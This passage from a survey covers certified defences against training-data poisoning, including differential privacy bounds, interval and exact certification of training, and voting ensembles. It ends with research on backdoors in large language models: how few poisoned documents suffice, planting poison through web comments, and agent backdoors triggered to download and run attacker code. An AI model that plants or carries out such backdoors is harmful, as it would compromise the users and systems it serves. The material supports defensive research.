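The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the attackers and the test images differ.

Later methods for cleaning training data have produced strong results, but without certificates. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) compresses each image into a limited set of learned patterns and rebuilds it, which tends to erase small changes. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, this cut the success rate of the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks to 0%, with clean accuracy above 91%. But *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a backdoor that often survives DataElixir, a defence that cleans images with diffusion models. After cleaning, the attack still succeeded 78.3% of the time on a CIFAR-10 data set and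 51.2% of the time on an ImageNet one.

### Differential privacy and the influence of one example

A randomised learner is ε-differentially private if changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε limits each example's influence more tightly.

The learner that averages 100 numbers between 0 and 1 can meet this condition by adding noise to its output. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 0.01. Suppose the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve whose height falls by a factor of e for every 0.02 from the centre. Moving the centre by 0.01 then changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^(0.01/0.02), so ε is 0.5. The noise adds an average error of 0.02 to the output.

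Privacy researchers developed this condition so that a model would reveal little about any one person. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits poisoning. An attacker who changes k examples could do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. After k changes,

probability with poison ≤ e^(kε) × probability on clean data.

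The outcome can be any event, such as a wrong label for one input or a test error above 20%. The condition holds however extreme the new example is, so it needs no constraint set. Some definitions count only insertions and deletions as single changes, so a replacement counts as two.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and a bad outcome has a probability of 1% on clean data. After four changes, its probability is at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%. After ten changes, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. Applying the same rule to the good outcome shows only that its probability is at least about 0.7%, which is too low to be a useful guarantee.

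The same factor limits how much the expected loss can grow, provided that the loss is never negative. If ε is 0.1, for example, an attacker has to change at least seven examples to double the expected loss.

Many practical learners satisfy only a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which lets each change add up to δ to the probability as well as multiplying it. After k changes, the extra amount is

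δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε at 0.5, a δ of 0.1% adds about one percentage point over four changes, raising the limit in the example from 7.4% to 8.4%.

Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the trained parameters and one that adds a random term to the loss before training. In line with the theory, their attacks grew stronger with more poisoned examples or a larger ε, but they never reached the theoretical limit. They suggest that the attacks may be too weak, or that the limit may be loose because it does not depend on how the learner works. In some of their tests, the limit also ruled out almost nothing. In one, they altered 100 wines in a set of 1,598 to make a model overrate a poor wine. With ε at 1, 100 changes can multiply a probability by up to e^100, or about 10^43.

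The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. In shuffle differential privacy, users randomise their own data before a shuffler mixes their messages. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious users can damage both the results and the privacy of such a system by poisoning it, and proposes a defence.

### Objections and replies

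The 7.4% limit is an average over the learner's random noise. An owner who trains one model might get a bad one, and the proof gives no way to tell. The usual fix is to train many private models and return their most common prediction. Suppose there are two classes, ε is 0.5, and a private model has a 10% chance of predicting the less likely one. Changing three examples can raise that chance to at most 45%, so the more likely prediction is certified against three changes. The owner has to estimate these probabilities by training enough models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also requires that the attacker not know the noise in advance. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full training set and the noise distribution, but not the values drawn.

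Noise also lowers accuracy, though better starting features can recover some of the loss. With one level of noise, Hong and colleagues raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0% by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also tried training for a few passes on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to denoised ones, and say that the guarantee still holds. But the proof requires noise to be added to the attacker's data before the model learns anything from it, and in those early passes the model trains on the images without noise.

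The smoothing certificates for images cover only small changes, while many attackers can submit whatever images they like. Rezaei and colleagues object that smoothing against poisoning needs strong assumptions about the attacker. These assumptions are more reasonable for clean-label attacks, where large changes might alert the people who check the labels. Label smoothing doesn't need to limit the size of each change, because an attacker can do nothing worse to a label than change it.

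Differential privacy gives guarantees even when an attacker replaces examples arbitrarily, but usually only for very few examples. According to Hong and colleagues, the certificate from private training on CIFAR-10 holds for only one changed example. By comparison, Levine and Feizi's vote among 50 models certified half the test images against nine insertions or deletions. Private training can still defend against known attacks. In Hong and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of gradient matching to 4%, compared with 9% for light denoising, but accuracy was 76.0% instead of 86.5%.

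### Tighter accounting for private training

Certificates from differential privacy are weak partly because a single pair (ε, δ) summarises a learner's behaviour too crudely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the pair with a privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Existing software can combine the profiles of many noisy steps with little loss of precision.

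The main application is DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks privately. At each step, the learner picks a random batch of examples, limits the size of each example's gradient, and adds noise to the sum. An attacker with more poisoned examples can get several into the same batch and have more influence on that step. The 2026 paper reports that an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues left out this effect, which could make its certificates overstate the protection. The new analysis treats each mix of insertions and deletions separately, so ten changes require 11 calculations. For an attacker who makes a given number of insertions and deletions, no better certificate is possible without using more information about the models. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis certified more than the earlier method.

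Privacy profiles also let an owner combine different kinds of noise, which a backdoor certificate needs to set separate limits for the training data and the test input. For instance, an owner can split the data among 100 models, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and add noise to the test image. Ten insertions or deletions can affect at most 10% of the models, and the guarantee from the test noise still holds for the rest. The researchers computed these joint certificates on both data sets, and others that used DP-SGD. The DP-SGD certificates still require the owner to train many models to estimate the probabilities.

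## Guarantees from analysing the training computation

Another group of methods keeps ordinary training, unlike voting and added noise, and works out which parameters an attacker could make it produce. Training is a fixed calculation given the data, the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If the attacker can change the data only within known limits, an analyst can carry those limits through the calculation to get a range for every parameter. If every model with parameters in these ranges gives an input the same label, no permitted attack can change that label.

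### One gradient step with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to carry the limits forward. It replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x. It trains on one example with x = 1 and a label y of 1, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then w − y. With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step changes the weight to

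w − 0.5 × (w − y).

Suppose the attacker may set the label anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and training starts at w = 0.

1. In the first step, the gradient lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so the new weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. In the second step, the gradient is lowest when w is 0.45 and y is 1.1, which gives −0.65, and highest when w is 0.55 and y is 0.9, which gives −0.35. The new weight therefore lies between 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625 and 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875.

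The first interval is exact, but the second is too wide. After two steps the weight is 0.75 × y, which lies between 0.675 and 0.825. The lower limit of 0.625 uses w = 0.45 at the start of the formula and w = 0.55 inside the gradient, although w has the same value in both places. Subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths, so the excess compounds. After ten steps, the interval is about 11.3 wide, while the true range is just under 0.2. The bound is still sound, but it is too wide to be useful.

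### Certified gradient-based training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, applied this idea to neural networks. They call their framework Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). For each batch of training examples, AGT does the following:

1. Bound each example's gradient as if the example were clean, for any parameters in the current range. The range already reflects poison in earlier batches.
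2. Bound each gradient again as if the attacker had altered that example too.
3. For each parameter, add up the upper limits from step 1, add the n largest increases that step 2 allows, and divide by the batch size. Do the same for the lower limits.
4. Use these limits to update the range of every parameter.

Step 3 also loosens the bound because it picks the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must use the same n examples for all of them.

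AGT covers two kinds of attacker. One can change the features and labels of up to n examples by limited amounts. The other can add or remove up to n arbitrary examples. Training must then also clip the gradients, because an extreme example could otherwise have an unlimited effect. For instance, if every entry of a gradient lies between −1 and 1, replacing 10 examples in a batch of 1,000 moves each entry of the average by at most 0.02. In both cases, n limits the number of examples the attacker can alter in each batch, not in the whole data set.

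Sosnin and colleagues bounded the gradients by combining plain intervals with an extended version of CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines. CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, but intervals were sometimes tighter for shallow, wide ones, so the researchers kept the tighter bound for each parameter. AGT typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

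The bounds depend heavily on how the model trains. On household electricity data, larger networks gave looser bounds and larger batches gave tighter ones, since 100 poisoned examples have less influence on a larger batch. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Flipped labels had an especially large effect. On a set of points forming two crescents, flipping five labels loosened the bounds about as much as making small feature changes to 200 examples.

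On MNIST with label flips, AGT certified more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' label smoothing only when there were few flips, and it never did better than Levine and Feizi's vote. However, the vote used 3,000 models, and AGT needs only one.

AGT gave more useful results when an owner fine-tuned an existing model on data from a less trusted source. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out scans of the rarest condition, drusen. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. If the attacker could only change labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans in each batch were poisoned, or 20% of the drusen scans. Below that level, fine-tuning provably helps even under such an attack. Backdoors were much harder to rule out.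 Even with no poisoned training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change test pixels by 0.009.

*Abstract Gradient Training* later extended the framework to differential privacy and to unlearning (removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model).

### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) considers an attacker who can change every feature of every training example and of the test input by a small amount. It carries plain intervals through training and prediction. On Two-Moons, another set of two crescents, it certified 75% of test points against changes of 0.001. On MNIST 1–7, where guessing would be right about half the time, it certified 60% against changes of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary image file.

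Lorenz and colleagues also analysed why the intervals can grow without limit. Even in a well-behaved convex problem, the usual proof that training converges fails once the parameter range includes the best parameters, because the interval calculation no longer identifies a direction towards the optimum. They recommend taking small steps, and as few as possible. Starting from a model pretrained on 100 clean examples also helped, because the model had less to learn from data the attacker could poison.

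Their next method, *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), removes the looseness within each step. It writes the whole step, from the prediction to the parameter update, as one optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the lowest and highest value each parameter can reach. In the one-weight example, the solver would treat both occurrences of w as the same number and find the exact range of 0.675 to 0.825.

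The paper gives a small network as an illustration. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 2, and its output is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The output's exact range is −4 to 0, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 2. To reach 2, the inputs would have to differ by 2 and add up to 0, which is impossible when neither can be negative.

MIBP-Cert is still not exact over several steps. After each update it keeps only a separate range for each parameter, so the next step has to allow for combinations of parameter values that no attack could produce. It also allows for an attacker who poisons the same example differently each time the example is used.

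The table shows the percentage of Two-Moons test points that each method certified when the attacker could change the training features but not the test input.

| Largest change to a feature | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| 0.001 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

The methods differ little when the changes are tiny. At a limit of 0.01, the exact steps make a large difference, and the results vary much less between runs. On a breast-cancer data set with the same limit, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases and FullCert certified 38%.

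The solver can also handle limits outside the usual threat models, including ones that describe honest errors in the data. Lorenz and colleagues used 714 health survey responses from adults over 50. Some respondents left mental health questions blank. Whatever the missing answers in the training data were, 98.6% of the model's predictions would have stayed the same. If any respondent might have overstated their mental health by one grade, 91.5% would have stayed the same. The model was right only 56.3% of the time.

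The method must solve two optimisation problems for every parameter at every step, and these can quickly become hard. With batches of 100 examples, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps when features could change by 0.01, and 174,552 when they could change by 0.1.

### Treating a very wide network as a kernel method

If a network is wide enough, an analyst can skip the training steps altogether. The neural tangent kernel is a measure of similarity between two examples. It reflects how far a training step on one example would change the network's output for the other, averaged over random starting parameters. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss and a suitable penalty gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this similarity. Its output for a test input t is

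y₁α₁Q₁ + y₂α₂Q₂ + … + yₘαₘQₘ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, either 1 or −1, Qᵢ is its similarity to t, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a constant C that training determines. The sign of the sum gives the predicted class.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used this equivalence to give the first certificates for graph neural networks against poisoned features, though these certificates are incomplete. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues obtained exact certificates against poisoned labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024).

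Flipping a label also changes the weights α, which makes the problem hard. But training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a list of equations and inequalities fully describes its solutions. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training process with that list. Since each label is 1 or −1, each product yᵢαᵢ is either αᵢ or −αᵢ, and an on/off variable with a few linear constraints can represent that choice exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. The solver looks for the permitted flips that push the output furthest towards the other class. If the output keeps its sign even then, the prediction is certified; otherwise, the solution lists label flips that change it.

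The tests used networks of documents and similar graphs with very few labels. One was a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers. When the attacker could flip one label, the most robust graph neural network had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 52.8% for the least robust among those singled out and 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignored the links. Because the certificates are exact, these differences can't come only from looser proofs for some models.

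At four flips, the method could not certify a single prediction of any graph network tested. Because the certificates are exact, some set of four flips changes each prediction, but the set differs between predictions. When Sabanayagam and colleagues required a single set of four flips for the whole test sample, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same in each of the graph networks they plotted. Adding a fifth flip lowered that share by less than one percentage point for two of the networks. The cause of this plateau is unclear.

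### What infinite width costs

For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. That ratio is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. A proof for a real network therefore has to show that the output keeps its sign by more than this margin, and some safe predictions will fail the test. The equivalence also describes an idealised training process, so it does not predict the result of a particular run with ordinary settings.

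Exact solutions are also slow to compute because the program has three on/off variables for every labelled example, which limits it to a few hundred labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, whose certificates for voting models appear in the earlier section on voting, reached CIFAR-10 by making C very small. If C is at most 1 divided by the largest total similarity between any training example and the whole training set, itself included, every weight α equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote of the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the test input.

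The best attack on such a vote is easy to find because it flips the labels with the largest contributions to the winning class first. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 to that class, for a total of 1.4. Flipping the first label turns 0.5 into −0.5 and lowers the total to 0.4. Flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.4 and changes the prediction. No other single flip lowers the total by more than the first, so one flip cannot change the prediction and the certified radius is one.

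The small C imposes a strong penalty that limits how closely the model can fit the data, which can reduce accuracy, but it removed the need to split the data. On MNIST 1–7, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used kernel regression, a related method. One kernel regression model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

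### Exact certification as one program

In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed the approximations from AGT without assuming infinite width. They wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem.

**Poison.** Each training example has a switch s that is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not. The switches may add up to at most n. If features can change by up to ε, the poisoned features x̃ must satisfy

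x − εs ≤ x̃ ≤ x + εs,

so an example whose switch is 0 stays as it was. Similar constraints cover changed labels and replaced examples.

Each training step becomes an equation in which the new parameters equal the old ones minus the learning rate times the average gradient on the poisoned batch. The hinge loss has zero gradient once an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so another switch records whether each example still contributes to the gradient.

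**Test errors.** A switch for each test input records whether the final model misclassifies it. The solver maximises the number of errors.

Some constraints multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and a poisoned feature, so the whole is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program.

Any set of values that satisfies every constraint describes an attack. It specifies permitted poison and the training run that would follow, so submitting that poison would cause exactly the number of errors given by those values. In the notation of the first section, the set gives a value of A.

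The solver gets an upper bound, U, on the true worst case, W, by letting the switches take fractional values such as 0.4 and replacing the products with looser limits. Every real attack also satisfies these easier constraints, so the maximum of the easier problem is at least W. U is called the dual bound, and it is a certificate even if the solver stops early.

The solver then splits the problem, for example by setting a certain switch to 0 in one version and 1 in the other, and bounds each version separately. The larger of the two bounds holds for the original problem and is often lower than the bound before the split. The solver can discard any version whose bound is no higher than the harm from the best attack found so far. As it continues, the best attack found gets stronger and the dual bound falls. Since the original program contains no approximation, any gap between them is due only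 to unfinished search, and at the optimum A = W = U. With AGT, a gap can remain however long the computer runs.

When the harm is a count, the best known attack and the dual bound can establish the worst case without matching exactly. If the attack causes nine errors and the bound is 9.7, the worst case is nine, because the number of errors must be whole.

### How far the exact method reaches

Sosnin and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. They used three small data sets:

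- **Iris** has measurements of flowers from two species, with 80 training examples and 20 test examples. The attacker could replace eight training examples with arbitrary points.
- **Diabetes** has 320 training patients, and the task is to predict how far the disease has progressed. The attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to stop training from converging. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down.
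- **Halfmoons** has 100 training points and 40 test points in two crescents. The attacker could flip labels. The model received nine features computed from the two coordinates, so that a linear layer could draw a curved boundary.

On Halfmoons, the problem mentioned in the first section, the solver could prove optimality only for fewer than six flips. With six or more, the dual bound was still a valid certificate.

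A purpose-built search helped to find attacks. Once the flips are fixed, ordinary training determines the rest of the program, so the search retrained many models at once on a graphics processor, swapping a few flips each time. For very small budgets, it could try every combination of flips.

Other improvements narrowed the ranges the solver uses for the model's outputs. On Iris, these lowered the dual bound faster but hardly improved the attack, while the retraining search found strong attacks quickly.

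The guarantee holds for one random seed and one order of the training data, and a replacement example must take the original's place in that order. AGT, FullCert and MIBP-Cert make the same assumption. An owner who retrains with a different seed needs a new proof.

These results are small even by the standards of certified training, but existing incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting Sosnin and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the small data sets, in which each poisoned example has more influence.

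### Flipping labels to change one prediction

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training labels an attacker has to flip to change the label of one test input. The attacker knows the victim uses a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the label the attacker wants.

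Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof starts from vertex cover, the known hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Gupta and colleagues build a training set with a negative example for each point and a positive example for each link. They choose the features so that the attacker can succeed only by relabelling at least one end of every link. An efficient way to calculate robustness would therefore also solve vertex cover efficiently. As printed, the argument works only for boundaries through the origin, because a classifier with a constant term can meet all the conditions without any flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero example with a positive label fixes this.

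Since the exact number is out of reach for large data sets, they bracket it:

- **From below:** divide the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part, and add up the results. One classifier has to serve all the parts in the real problem, so it cannot need fewer flips than separate classifiers that each suit their own part.
- **From above:** add many copies of the test input with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count the original training examples it gets wrong. Flipping exactly those labels produces data that this classifier fits perfectly.

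For one handwritten 0, flipping two labels out of 1,404 was enough for a linear classifier to read it as a 4. Over all the test inputs in 15 data sets, the brackets were usually wide:

| Data set | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

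The averages conceal large differences. On Census Income, the lower bound was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them.

Neither bound transfers directly to a classifier trained in the usual way. Even after the flips from the upper bound, training may produce a different classifier from the one the attacker intends. With those flips, an ordinary classifier gave the desired label only 33% of the time on Census Income and 17% on the digits, but 99% on one set of film reviews.

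The lower bound can also overstate safety, so an owner should not treat it as a certified radius. The definition of robustness requires a perfect fit to the poisoned labels. If every linear classifier misclassifies at least 50 clean training examples, robustness is therefore at least 50 for every test input, including any that a normally trained classifier already labels as the attacker wants.

### Measuring what is still unknown

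Running an attack and a certifier under the same threat model quantifies the remaining uncertainty, as Costa and colleagues' intervals did for logistic regression. The comparison is valid only if the attack matches the setting the certificate covers. AGT's budget applies to each batch, so when n is 100, AGT allows for a stronger attacker than one who poisons 100 examples in the whole data set. Similarly, averaging an attack's results over many random seeds does not test a proof that covers one seed.

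A wide gap can come from a weak attack, a loose proof, or both, and its width alone is not enough to tell which. In the one-weight example, an attacker who tries both extreme labels finds a range of just under 0.2 after ten steps, while intervals allow a range of 11.3. That attack is optimal, so the whole gap comes from the proof. For neural networks, TGDA showed that part of the gap came from the weakness of older attacks. Solving small problems exactly can help to tell these cases apart, because the solutions show where a relaxation loses precision and what an optimal attack looks like.

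The single program can also use both kinds of research. Sosnin and colleagues point out that a solver can take any existing attack as its starting solution, and that any tighter relaxation improves the solver's dual bound.

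## Estimates and guarantees for large language models

Large language models learn from the biggest training sets, and outsiders write most of the text in them. Developers first pretrain a model on text from the public web, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of instructions and preferences. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to the pretraining data.

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all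 those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. This came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The other half got half or double that amount per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data.

The backdoor was fairly harmless, meant only to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

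Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Stating the budget as a percentage would obscure how similar the two attacks were. With 0.001% of the tokens, an attacker could insert about 71 documents of this length into the smaller model's training data, fewer than the 100 that failed, but about 1,550 into the larger model's, six times as many as the attack needed.

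The attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in a test on a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor switched the output from English to German. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

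Like any measured attack, this one gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Souly and colleagues did not optimise their documents, so the failure at 100 shows only that 100 documents of this kind were too few. The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

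### When clean data strengthens the poison

Extra clean data had little effect on the attack in these experiments, but it matters a great deal in others. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the success of its attack on fine-tuning data depended on the percentage of poison, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Percentages are also the natural measure of overall damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the relative rise in perplexity on clean text as C × εᵃ, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens. The fitted values of both C and a change with model size and during training, so a curve measured on one model cannot simply be applied to another.

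Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make a harmless-looking poison work. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

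Training on only the poisoned examples for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

The number lists rely on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output. But Clarke and colleagues also found the pattern in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

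Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poison, so training can attribute the trait to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that out and leave the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, which predicts the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger appears:

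L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Unlimited clean data would raise it only to 77%, because the term c/p remains.

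In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula is only a rough account and does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments involved fine-tuning two small language models, so the effect on pretraining is unknown.

An evaluator who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with similar clean data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

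### From a web page to a deployed model

An attacker who publishes text online has to get it past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing so with comments posted on other people's web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced comments in the archived copies with planted text and ran the pages through standard processing. About 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% for a random page.

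At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would have to post on only a little over 6,000. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it may take many more than 250 short comments to have the same effect.

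Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Planted advertisements failed before the rewriting step because their main content did not appear in the extracted text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can survive post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant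 where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear without the attacker's help.

The file-path trigger worked much better than the rare string. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. The file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string succeeded on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

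Hu and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, and the largest model still sometimes produced the command when 0.0005% of its pretraining data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' attack was stronger in larger models, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over another after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The studies differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree. For example, Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, and their larger models trained on more data, while all of Hu and colleagues' models trained on the same amount.

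### Certificates for fine-tuning and preference training

Certificates for text generation so far cover only post-training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* divides 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model, 100 to each, and the trained copies vote on which tool to call. The certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to change to make the vote select a different valid call. The median was 249, or 0.5% of the training set, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can guarantee.

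The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Training and deploying the copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but producing a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay but would require much more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

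All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, which probably helps them agree after so little training. This shared starting point also limits the guarantee to the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model already had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and all 500 might vote for the attacker's output.

Longer answers are harder to certify because each token affects the ones that follow. The researchers also tested preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They split the data among 20 copies of the model and used the run-off vote described earlier. They could certify the first token of the answer against nine changes to the data for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the certified part of an answer was only about one token long.

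Ruling out a particular harmful answer was easier. Against nine changes to the data, the certified stretch in which no attack could produce the harmful wording averaged about eight or nine tokens. For one kind of preference training, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker may have to add a large set of poisoned preferences to mislead the model.

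A developer can also avoid preference labels by using GRPO, a training method that can score a model's answers with fixed rules, such as whether a result is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves no outside preference labels to poison if the developer controls the whole training process. But Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived a clean GRPO stage, so the method does not remove poison from earlier stages.

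### What it would take to certify against 250 documents

The voting defences described earlier could in principle cover pretraining. Since each inserted document can narrow the winner's lead by two votes, certifying a prediction against 250 insertions requires a lead of at least 500. Even if all the models agree, that takes 500 separately trained models, or 501 if the rival wins ties. If 80% of the models choose one token and 10% choose the next most popular, the lead would require about 715 models.

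The table shows what using 500 models would involve for the 13-billion-parameter model and its 260 billion tokens. Training computation is given relative to one ordinary run and is assumed to be proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Approach | Parameters per model | Tokens per model | Total tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the data and shrink the models | 26 million | 520 million | 260 billion | 1/500 |
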